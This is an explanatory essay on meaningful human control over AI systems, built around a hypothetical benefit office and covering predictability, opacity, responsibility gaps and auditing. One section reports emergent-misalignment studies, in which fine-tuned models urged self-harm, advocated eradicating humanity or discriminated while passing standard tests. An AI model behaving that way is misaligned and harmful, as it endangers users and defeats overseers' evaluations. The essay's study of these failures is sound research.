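# Human control over AI systems: predictability, opacity and the difficulty of auditing outputs

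## What it means for a person to control an AI system

Human control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people can steer what the system does and answer for it afterwards. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers study it because AI systems now do work that used to need a person's judgement, from screening job applicants to picking out military targets. *Meaningful human control* is the common name for control that makes it fair to hold people responsible for what the system does.

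A person does not control an AI system just by being present. They can sit at the screen and press the key that makes each decision final without knowing whether the decision was right.

In a hypothetical public office that pays benefits to people on low incomes, an AI system reads 1,000 claims a day and proposes to grant or refuse each one. A caseworker signs each decision. A software company supplied the system, a manager chose to use it, and parliament wrote the rules on who is entitled to what. If the system proposes a wrong refusal and the caseworker signs it, which of these people was in control?

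### From written rules to fitted weights

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rule. If the declared income is under the limit, grant; otherwise refuse. Anyone who can read the code can find that line and change it. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour another way: a training procedure fits a set of numbers, the weights, to examples. A toy version of the office's system, with made-up values, needs only two of them:

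score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if the income is under the limit, x₂ is 1 if a payslip is missing, and each is 0 otherwise. The program proposes a grant whenever the score is above zero. Nobody chooses w₁ and w₂. They start at arbitrary values, and the training program goes through old claims, compares each proposal with the caseworker's decision, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the mismatch. Suppose it ends at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −3. The program then proposes a grant for a poor claimant with a payslip, who scores 2, and a refusal for one without, who scores −1. A missing payslip outweighs poverty because caseworkers in the old files tended to decide that way, rightly or wrongly, even though no one wrote it as a rule.

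A neural network chains together many sums of this kind, with further steps in between, and the largest have billions of weights or more. At that size, a single weight no longer corresponds to a single rule. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias contrasted networks with older expert systems, which store knowledge as explicit statements that people can inspect and correct. A network contains no such statements, so people find out what it has learned by giving it test cases and examining the outputs. Researchers have since worked out how to read some of what a network stores, though far from all of it. Matthias also noted that a network can learn distinctions its trainer could never write down as a procedure, which accounts for much of both its appeal and the trouble it causes.

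A language model is a neural network that continues text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Then they train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Because of the random selection, the model can grant a claim on one run and refuse the same claim on another. If it gives a reason for the refusal, the same process generates that reason, which may not match what caused the result.

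An AI agent is a language model with tools, run in a loop by software. The software carries out some of the model's outputs as actions, adds the results to the model's input, and runs the model again until the task is finished. The benefit system only makes proposals, but it would become an agent if it could query the tax register and write to claimants for missing payslips. Each step would then change the input to the next, so a small early error could affect many later steps before a caseworker looks at the file.

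### A phrase from the weapons debate

The demand for meaningful human control began with weapons. In March 2013, the British government promised in parliament that weapon systems would always operate under human control. A month later, in *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 compared that promise with the Ministry of Defence's doctrine. According to the doctrine note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on information from its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and would be lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

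Article 36 objected that the word "control" excluded almost nothing. Some human always sets some parameters of a mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in that sense. The group asked for meaningful human control over *individual attacks*. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 added that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. The benefit office has the same problem in a milder form. A manager who approves the system's instructions in January sets the parameters for every refusal until December without considering any of them individually.

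Governments accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than a ban on autonomous weapons. According to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), this was because the phrase left room for some autonomous functions, people without technical training could understand it, and diplomats could avoid their old dispute over what "autonomy" means. But the phrase was also vague. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, observed that it was being used without the words "over individual attacks", so one delegation could mean control over the weapon while another meant control over certain of its functions.

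In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote that the word "meaningful" serves mainly to show that the concept of meaningful human control still needs defining. They proposed that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, that the user should have accurate information, that someone should be able to intervene in time, and that someone should be accountable. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition, and no place for the concept in existing international humanitarian law.

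### The tracking and tracing conditions

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account of human control. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory from the free will debate, in which a person is responsible for an action if she has *guidance control* over it. This requires two things. First, the mechanism that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act otherwise, and to act on it, in a wide enough range of circumstances. Second, the mechanism must be her own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for it.

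An agoraphobic man who sees that he should step outside to help someone, but can't, fails the first test. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin passes at least the second, because she knows she has left the choice to chance and she remains responsible for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat machines as part of the mechanism by which people decide and act. If we accept this, both tests apply to the people and the machine together.

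Responsiveness to reasons becomes the *tracking condition*. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. For the benefit office, tracking the facts means that two "what if" statements hold:

- If the claimant were not entitled, the system would not propose a grant.
- If the claimant were entitled, it would.

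These claims cover cases that didn't happen as well as the one that did, so a run of correct proposals doesn't establish them. The system must also track human reasons. If parliament raised the income limit, for example, the system's proposals would have to change accordingly. On this account, the system must respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to whichever human moral reasons bear on the situation. A probabilistic system can qualify without being perfect, but people have to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

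*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. By the same standard, a benefit system that responds to the claimant's surname as well as their income is not tracking entitlement.

The ownership test becomes the *tracing condition*. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must (a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world, and (b) understand, or be in a position to understand, that other people may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and the role they occupy. The idea descends from cases like the drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility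 traces back to the decision to drink. (Finding out what caused one particular wrong output is a separate job, error tracing, despite the similar name.)

Tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able to prevent harm, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and the designers have a duty to make that check possible.

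Both conditions are necessary. A system that does fine work without satisfying them is, on this account, a fine system outside meaningful human control.

### A classifier that tracked snow

The standard example of failed tracking is a program that Ribeiro and colleagues built for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

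The program could look respectable when judged by its results. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. In the two errors, the program mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky with snow for a wolf. Ten of the students said they trusted the program to work in the real world, and only 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using.

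The program fails the first "what if" for tracking because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case as though the program had turned out this way by accident, but the researchers who built it made a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice. The case therefore shows what a tracking failure looks like and how a decent score can hide one, but it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen by accident.

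The same thing could happen in the benefit office without anyone planning it. Suppose an advice centre helped many past claimants, took on only strong cases, and attached a typed cover letter to each claim. Training could then produce a system that responds to the cover letter. It would do well on the old files but refuse an entitled claimant who wrote her own letter by hand.

### When nobody can fairly answer for the harm

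A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Matthias's classic argument that such gaps exist starts with a candle. If you burn your house down while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles aren't supposed to explode. The operating manual, whether written or implicit, specifies how the device will behave, and this transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the maker to the user.

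Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting and losing his firm a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own parameters since leaving the factory, and the building's operator was even less able to. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he separates that from responsibility for this particular incident. Others doubt that responsibility gaps exist at all, and a critic could argue here that someone who knowingly puts an unpredictable machine to work has accepted responsibility for what follows.

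The lift is also a somewhat special case because it keeps learning while it runs. A language model in an office usually keeps the same weights between updates, so the supplier can test the same model that the office will use. This weakens Matthias's argument but doesn't refute it, because a thousand claims a day will include combinations of circumstances that no tester thought of.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that can arise from a normal division of labour, without any exotic learning. The programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume the commanders will take care of that. The commanders accept that the decisions are theirs but, for lack of training or experience, think the weapon is more capable than it is. The programmers satisfy half (a) of the tracing condition and the commanders satisfy half (b), but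 nobody satisfies the full condition, because the same person must satisfy both halves.

This version seems more worrying for an office because it can happen without anyone behaving badly. The supplier's engineers know that the system often misreads handwritten payslips, and they expect caseworkers to check. The manager accepts responsibility for refusals but believes the system reads payslips about as well as her staff do. Making the caseworker sign doesn't fix this, because a signature gives them neither the ability nor the authority to control the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should match both.

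### What unpredictability, opacity and untraceable errors damage

*Unpredictability* mostly undermines tracing. If nobody can predict what the system will do with an unusual claim, or even whether the result will be acceptable, then nobody understands its possible effects in the way half (a) requires. Unpredictability can also undermine tracking. If the system grants a claim on one run and refuses it on another with an identical file, something other than entitlement made the difference, as if the mercury had jumped in a room at constant temperature.

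*Opacity* is the degree to which people cannot know or understand how a system reaches its outputs. An opaque system might respond to exactly the right reasons, but perhaps not "demonstrably and verifiably". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies the two conditions to scientific research, reads those words strictly. On its reading, tracking does not hold if nobody can establish that it does, and tracing does not hold if nobody can understand how the behaviour unfolds. That may be too strict if "establish" means looking inside the model, since outside tests can establish quite a lot. For example, a tester can change only the surname on a claim and see whether the proposal changes. But such tests only cover the changes somebody thought to try.

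Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues discuss a hypothetical hiring system that has much in common with the benefit office. It scores video interviews from facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets the passing mark, but neither the employer nor the candidate gets an explanation of the scores. The employer can therefore raise or lower the mark without knowing whether the score depends on a candidate's willingness to learn or on their accent.

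*Untraceable errors* weaken human control over time. Suppose a claimant wins her appeal and nobody can discover why the system proposed the refusal. The office can correct her case but doesn't know what to fix in the system, which keeps tracking whatever wrong property it was tracking before. The staff also learn nothing about the system's limits, which gradually undermines half (a) of tracing. Still, one unexplained error doesn't destroy tracing outright. A manager might know that the system gets two claims in a hundred wrong (an invented rate), know roughly which kinds of claim they are, and accept responsibility for running it on those terms. She would satisfy the tracing condition even though she couldn't explain any single mistake.

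### Bad ends, and the question of whose reasons

Control in this sense doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack for military advantage. The weapon does what she wants, and she understands both its limits and her own role. They count both conditions as satisfied, which is why she is clearly culpable. A minister who ordered the benefit system to refuse every borderline claim to save money would have it under control in the same way. Less control doesn't always mean worse results either, since, as Abbink and colleagues point out, a self-driving car can't drive drunk.

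The other, more basic difficulty is that the tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but the 2018 account deliberately leaves open whose reasons those are. They may be those of the operator, designers, legislators or policy-makers. Even for the husky program, whether it meets the condition depends on whose reasons count. It failed for the purpose of sorting photographs of animals, but it did what the researchers wanted, which was to have a classifier with a hidden flaw.

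Later work on the account sorts reasons by their distance from the action. A driver who steers right has a near reason, to leave the motorway, and more distant ones, to get home and be rested for work tomorrow. In the benefit office, a caseworker's near reason may be to clear today's files, while the distant reason, which is why the office exists, is to get people in need what the law grants them. A system that helps clear the files by refusing anything complicated serves the near reason but defeats the distant one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents and concludes that a system can track near reasons impeccably while failing to track distant ones.

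There is also a dispute over what a reason is. A *motivating* reason is whatever moves a person to act, while a *normative* reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of acting. The two differ when someone is mistaken. A caseworker who wrongly believes that students can't claim has a motivating reason to refuse a student, but no normative one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* takes up the view that a system must track normative reasons. On this view, a system that reproduced the caseworker's mistake would not be under meaningful control.

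That seems right for the office, but if only good reasons count, it is no longer obvious that the commander's unlawful weapon satisfies the tracking condition, and the gap between a controlled system and a good one becomes narrower than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow. Tracking may also no longer show who is responsible. Many moral theories hold that a good reason is a reason for everybody, so if needless hardship counts against a refusal, it does so for the caseworker, the manager and the engineer alike. Knowing that the system tracked such a reason would then not help determine which of them is responsible for the result. The tracing condition alone would have to settle that, by identifying the people who understood the system and knew they were responsible for its refusals.

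## Finding out how predictable the system is

The manager of the benefit office can answer for the system only if she can predict some of its behaviour. How much she can predict depends on what she tries to predict. She could try to predict the exact words it will produce about tomorrow's first claim, or only whether its proposal will be acceptable.

### The exact output, or only whether it will be acceptable

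*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability by how well a person can tell what an AI system is going to do. That includes correct outputs as well as incorrect ones, because a system can work as designed and still produce a formally correct output that nobody wanted or foresaw. Suppose an office uses an AI system to decide claims, its rules allow it to refuse any claim with a missing page, and its scanner starts dropping pages. The system would then refuse hundreds of people while following the rules.

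UNIDIR relates predictability to what people expect. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) writes that AI should do what we expect it to do, and for intelligible reasons. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarises that study as finding that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, since it depends on the user's capacity to understand the system and on the environment. The supplier's engineer may be able to predict what the benefit system will do when the caseworker cannot, and the system may stop being predictable in April, when the rules on housing costs change.

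*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets a more modest aim. It defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as whether an answer is correct or an action is safe. People often use AI to get outputs they couldn't have produced themselves, so predicting every word would be impractical and sometimes pointless. This definition is more useful to the office, which needs to know whether a proposal will match the claimant's entitlement more than how it will be worded. However, someone first has to define what counts as acceptable. If the office's standard is "complies with the rules on missing pages", the refusals caused by the scanner would count as acceptable.

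An average success rate isn't enough for this kind of prediction. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars, all of which succeed 62.5% of the time. For the first, a simple formula that uses only how winding the road is predicts success quite well. For the second, a formula that uses only fog also predicts it quite well. Predicting the success of two others takes both features, and the last two show no simple pattern in either, if they have a pattern at all. A passenger can check a map and avoid taking the first car on roads where it is likely to fail, but she can't tell in advance when the last two will fail.

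The difference can be put as a number. Let v be 1 if a trip succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p be the probability of success that a predictor gives beforehand. The system's unpredictability is then

U = the lowest average of (p − v)² that any available predictor achieves.

If every trip simply succeeds or fails and no feature helps, the best predictor gives 0.625 every time and U is about 0.23. If the map fully determines whether a trip succeeds, U is 0. The word "available" matters because a crude predictor may miss a pattern that more data or a better method could reveal. If the process itself involves chance, some uncertainty remains however good the predictor is. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, no predictor gets U below 0.21.

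A car that crashes on every trip also has a U of 0, so nobody should choose a system for its predictability alone. The office wants to find the system's *validity envelope*, the range of cases in which success is both likely and predictable.

### Predicting which claims will go wrong

Finding that range takes some ordinary statistics:

1. Collect old claims for which staff know the right decision, run the system on them, and mark each proposal right or wrong.
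2. Describe each claim by features that are available beforehand, such as the number of documents or whether the claimant is self-employed.
3. Fit a predictor that turns these features into a probability that the proposal will be wrong.
4. Test the predictor on claims that played no part in the fitting.
5. Choose a limit, and give every claim above it to a caseworker to decide from scratch.

Step 1 is probably the hard part. Successful appeals reveal some wrong refusals, but many people never appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against a grant. If the office treats every unchallenged decision as correct, the predictor learns which claimants appeal. So somebody has to decide a sample of claims again, carefully and without seeing the first decision.

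For language models, the features can come from the text itself. *No Answer Needed* (2025) is mainly about predictors that use the tested model's internal values, but it compares them with others that need only the question. For these, another model converts the question's text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers. The researchers trained standard classifiers on these embeddings to predict whether the tested model's answers would be marked correct. This doesn't require access to the tested model's internals, so the office could do it without the supplier's help.

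Suppose 20 of the day's 1,000 proposals are wrong, and the predictor sends the 100 riskiest claims to caseworkers. If those 100 contain 15 of the errors, 5 remain among the other 900. If the predictor is no better than chance, the 100 contain about 2 errors, and 18 get through. (All these numbers are invented.)

A predictor can be useless in this way and still be accurate on average. If it gives every claim a 2% risk, and 2% of proposals are wrong, it has perfect *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed rates. But it lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher risks to the claims that do go wrong, which the office needs to decide which files to hand over. *PredictaBoard* (2025) takes discrimination into account by scoring a model and its predictor as a pair, based on the share of cases they need not reject. The score leaves out how bad a rejection is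 compared with an error, so the office would have to weigh, for example, half an hour of a caseworker's time against a claimant's month without rent money.

It would take less effort to ask the model how sure it is. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimates shrank in successive Claude models but showed no trend in the GPT and Llama families.

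In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each one how confident it was after it had finished a task. Calibration was noticeably better in the recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A stated confidence of 90% may now be about right on average and still not help the office decide which claims to check.

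A model's internal values are sometimes more informative than its answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a weighted sum of values inside the network, can predict whether a model will solve mathematics and programming problems before it produces any text. An office that buys a model through a supplier's website usually can't see those values and would have to ask the supplier to run the probe.

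The office has to check whichever predictor it uses on its own task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance varied a great deal between prediction tasks on the same dataset, and that general expertise in a subject didn't explain the variation. A good result on estimating claimants' income would therefore be little evidence that a system can judge their fitness for work. The models' probabilities for individuals were poorly calibrated, but in many tasks the models were more accurate when those probabilities were extreme. The office could let the system propose a decision when its probability is near 0 or 1, and pass the cases in between to a person.

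### Identical claims with different results

Random selection of tokens is the most obvious source of unpredictability. Engineers can switch it off by setting the *temperature* to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, the same claim often gets different answers. Computers round the results of their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Where two tokens are almost equally probable, the last digit determines which one the software takes, and the answers differ from that point on.

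Rabanser and colleagues measured how much this matters. They ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it. (Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so some of their variation may come from ordinary sampling.) If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the consistency score for that task is

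(2p − 1)².

Five successes out of five score 1 for consistency, and so do five failures. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was modest for every model, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Two sets of tasks are a narrow base for a claim about AI agents in general, and 26 tasks is a small number, but nothing in the results suggests that the problem is disappearing by itself.

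This means a claimant's outcome could depend on how busy a server was when the system processed her file. The office can measure how often outcomes vary by running a few hundred claims five times each. This will also help when it later needs to reproduce a fault.

### Wording and unfamiliar claims

Claimants may describe the same facts in different words, one writing that her employer cut her hours and another that she lost shifts. To test whether such differences affect results, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task's instructions in five ways that kept the meaning, and compared the success rates. Some models handled the rewritten versions well, while others did noticeably worse. The same models mostly coped with real technical problems, such as tools that failed or returned an error. The researchers found this counterintuitive, which suggests that it is risky to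 guess which disturbances will matter.

They also changed the format of the data the agents worked with, such as the order of fields or the way dates were written, and most models handled that too. But a new date format is only a small change. The office will eventually get claims that differ in substance from anything in the training files: a new type of work contract, a benefit that parliament created last month, a flood that destroys everyone's payslips in one town. Spazian and colleagues list differences between development data and deployment data among the most common data problems in autonomous systems, and add that testing may not cover every issue a complex environment will produce.

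The predictor of success has the same weakness because it was also trained on old claims. It may rate a claim as low risk because its training data include no similar claim that went wrong. So the office needs a separate rule for new kinds of claims, such as handing over every claim under a provision less than a year old, until it has enough marked results to refit the predictor.

### Side effects of training

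Retraining a model on one subject can change how it behaves on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) using only insecure computer code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating the eradication of humanity. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, with incorrect advice and even with examples that each look harmless.

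The code itself doesn't seem to be the cause. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). That paper proposes that the model already contains something like a bad character, represented by a few directions in its internal numerical values, and that fine-tuning strengthens it. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the directions produce the effect in the models tested. Other groups attribute the effect to the intent implied by the data or to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open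 because each group worked with different models and data.

How well can anyone predict the effect? Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested each result for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out test questions from the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, their measure is

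Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the possible worsening that took place. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, it ran from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, and the size of the model gave no clear guidance. Both extremes need some caution. The fine-tuning method may simply have had little grip on the first model's unusual architecture, and the second lost some general competence, which may account for part of its score.

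Their most useful result for the benefit office is that two models can score the same on the usual test and still behave differently. Most studies ask a fine-tuned model a small set of open-ended questions and report a single rate of misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, and in 68% of the pairs the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on those eight questions, yet their average Δ for discrimination was 0.18. A supplier could run the usual test, find no problem, and deliver a system that had started to treat claimants differently according to their origin. AI judges did the scoring, and the researchers trained each combination only once, so the exact figures could change.

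None of these studies tested benefit decisions, and old case files are very different from insecure code. But a supplier who fine-tunes a model on the office's past decisions, some of them wrong, can't assume that the training will change the model's behaviour only on that subject. Some warning may be possible beforehand. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal numerical values on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. Someone still has to think of the questions. For now, the office should treat a retrained model as a new system and measure it again.

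### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose the office turns its system into an agent that handles each claim in 20 steps: it opens the file, reads the payslip, queries the tax register and so on. Suppose also that each step is right 99.9% of the time, that errors are independent, and that a single wrong step spoils the claim. These numbers are invented. The chance that all 20 steps are right is

0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.980,

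so about 2% of claims go wrong, or 20 a day. At 99% per step, which still sounds good, the figure would be 18%, or about 180 a day.

Real errors are rarely independent. If they cluster within claims, for example because a badly scanned file causes errors at several steps, fewer claims go wrong. In the extreme case, where all 20 steps fail on the same files, only 0.1% of claims are wrong, or one a day. As long as each step fails 0.1% of the time, the average number of wrong claims is between 1 and 20 a day, however the errors within a claim are related. Independent errors produce an average close to the top of that range.

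Errors that cluster *across* claims are harder to plan for. If errors were independent, the office would see between about 11 and 29 wrong proposals on most days, and could plan for that. But every claim goes through the same weights, so one change can cause errors in many claims at once. If the system makes no mistakes for 49 days, and on the fiftieth a large employer changes its payslips and all 1,000 proposals are wrong, the average is still 20 a day, and a manager who knew only that average would be badly prepared.

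The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a later step exposes an earlier mistake, for example when the tax register contradicts a misread payslip. Fewer claims then end up wrong than calculated. However, if the agent has already written to the claimant's landlord, it can't take the letter back after noticing the mistake.

### Erratic and systematic failures

Whether a system makes the same mistake every time or a different one on each run affects what the office can do about it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard decomposition from statistics:

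error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers calculate what share of the error is variance. A share of 0 means the model fails the same way on every run, and a share of 1 means its failures are entirely erratic.

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from several 2025 models, on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more erratic its failures were. Because this could just mean that hard questions take longer, the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer runs were again more erratic, although about as accurate as the shorter ones. Larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors became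 more systematic with size, while on the hardest ones they tended to become more erratic, though this second trend was noisy.

Erratic errors are the easier kind to reduce, because the office can run the system several times and take the majority answer. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging over several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but did not change bias. If the system gets a certain claim wrong on 30% of runs, a majority of five independent runs gets it wrong about 16% of the time. Voting only helps if the right answer is the more common one. If the system gets the claim wrong on 60% of runs, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time. Voting also doesn't work for an agent that sends letters, because each run would send another letter.

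Voting does not remove systematic errors, however many votes are taken, but these errors are the easier kind to predict because they depend on something in the claim that a predictor can learn. The office should expect many of them. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they warn that bias could come to dominate where the training objective itself is wrong. If a benefit system learned from old decisions, its training objective is wrong wherever caseworkers were consistently mistaken about the law.

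### Is AI unpredictable in principle?

Some people think that no amount of measurement can make AI predictable. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2019 that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than themselves, even if they know its goal. If you could predict every action it would choose, you could choose those actions yourself, so it wouldn't be more intelligent than you.

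Yampolskiy's argument is plausible for exact actions, but it doesn't extend to outcomes. A beginner playing a chess program can't predict its moves, but she can confidently predict that she will lose. A predictor also doesn't always have to match the system's intelligence, since someone with a copy of the program can often run it and look at the result before deciding whether to use it. The argument is stronger where people can't judge the result even after seeing it, as might happen with a design for a new drug. With benefit claims, however, a caseworker with enough time can usually work out whether a proposal is right.

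A second argument comes from Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never refuses an entitled claimant". They could give it a program that first runs another program, P, and refuses an entitled claimant as soon as P finishes. This combined program has the property exactly when P runs forever, so the checker could be used to find out, for every P, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

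The theorem rules out a method that works for *all* programs. It doesn't show that any particular program is unpredictable, and programmers often prove things about particular programs. It also depends on programs that may run for ever. A language model that reads a claim of limited length and must stop after a set number of tokens always finishes, and it could receive only finitely many claims, so in principle the office could try them all. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible claims of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to try. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that a fully deterministic system would be perfectly predictable with unlimited computation, but that finding the perfect predictor is generally intractable.

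The office can still get useful guarantees if it keeps the system's job small. A few lines of ordinary code can replace any output other than "grant" or "refuse" with "send to a caseworker", and an engineer can prove that only these three outputs will reach the file, whatever the weights are. Another line can send every proposed refusal to a person, so that the system never refuses anyone by itself. Testing can then put statistical limits on how often the remaining outputs are wrong, as long as new claims resemble those in the test. Each tool the office adds, such as access to email or the power to change records, makes such proofs harder to write and the test claims less like the real ones.

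## Deciding what has to be understood about the system

A manager can find out how often the benefit system goes wrong, and on which kinds of claim, without learning how it gets from a payslip to a refusal. People disagree about whether she also has to understand that. Her lack of understanding could have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

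In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity.

*Secrecy* means that someone could say more about the system but won't. COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and several US states use it in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) reports that its developer treats the calculations as trade secrets, so outsiders can't audit them. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, and the benefit office could require it in the contract.

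Disclosure does not fix a *lack of expertise*. If the supplier hands over the code, training data and test results but nobody at the office can understand them, the office still has to train its staff or hire an engineer.

*Complexity* remains an obstacle even for experts with full access. If a government published every weight of the neural network in its benefit system, both claimants and engineers would see billions of numbers they could not easily interpret. The remedies are to choose a simpler model or to use research tools that recover part of what the network has learned.

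Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if, for example, it has too many weights for anyone to go through, or the supplier replaces the model before reviewers finish examining it. It is opaque in principle if nobody can understand it, for instance because nobody can say how its inner layers relate to the task. They think almost all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. "In principle" may be too strong, given those research tools, but an office that has to decide this year whether to buy a system can't wait for the tools to improve.

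### The case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with *interpretable* models, which are simple enough to read, instead of using an opaque model and a second model to explain it. The second model could replace the first if the two always agreed. But if they sometimes disagree, some of the explanations are wrong, and the person relying on them can't tell which.

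Rudin also disputes that the opaque model is needed. On court records from Florida, a few if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than a hundred items of information. Anyone can read these rules and object to the one that mentions sex, and a defendant can notice if the court has the wrong number of previous offences.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, also prefer interpretable models to after-the-fact explanations, which they call "fool's gold", but they expect interpretable models to be less accurate in some cases. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables in which every column has a clear meaning. Parts of a benefit claim, such as income, rent and number of children, fit in a table like that. But claims also include letters and photographs of payslips, and nobody has a short list of rules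 for reading handwriting. If an interpretable model wrongly refused 30 people a day and an opaque one wrongly refused 10 (both numbers are invented), an office that chose the interpretable model in order to understand its decisions would leave 20 more people a day without money.

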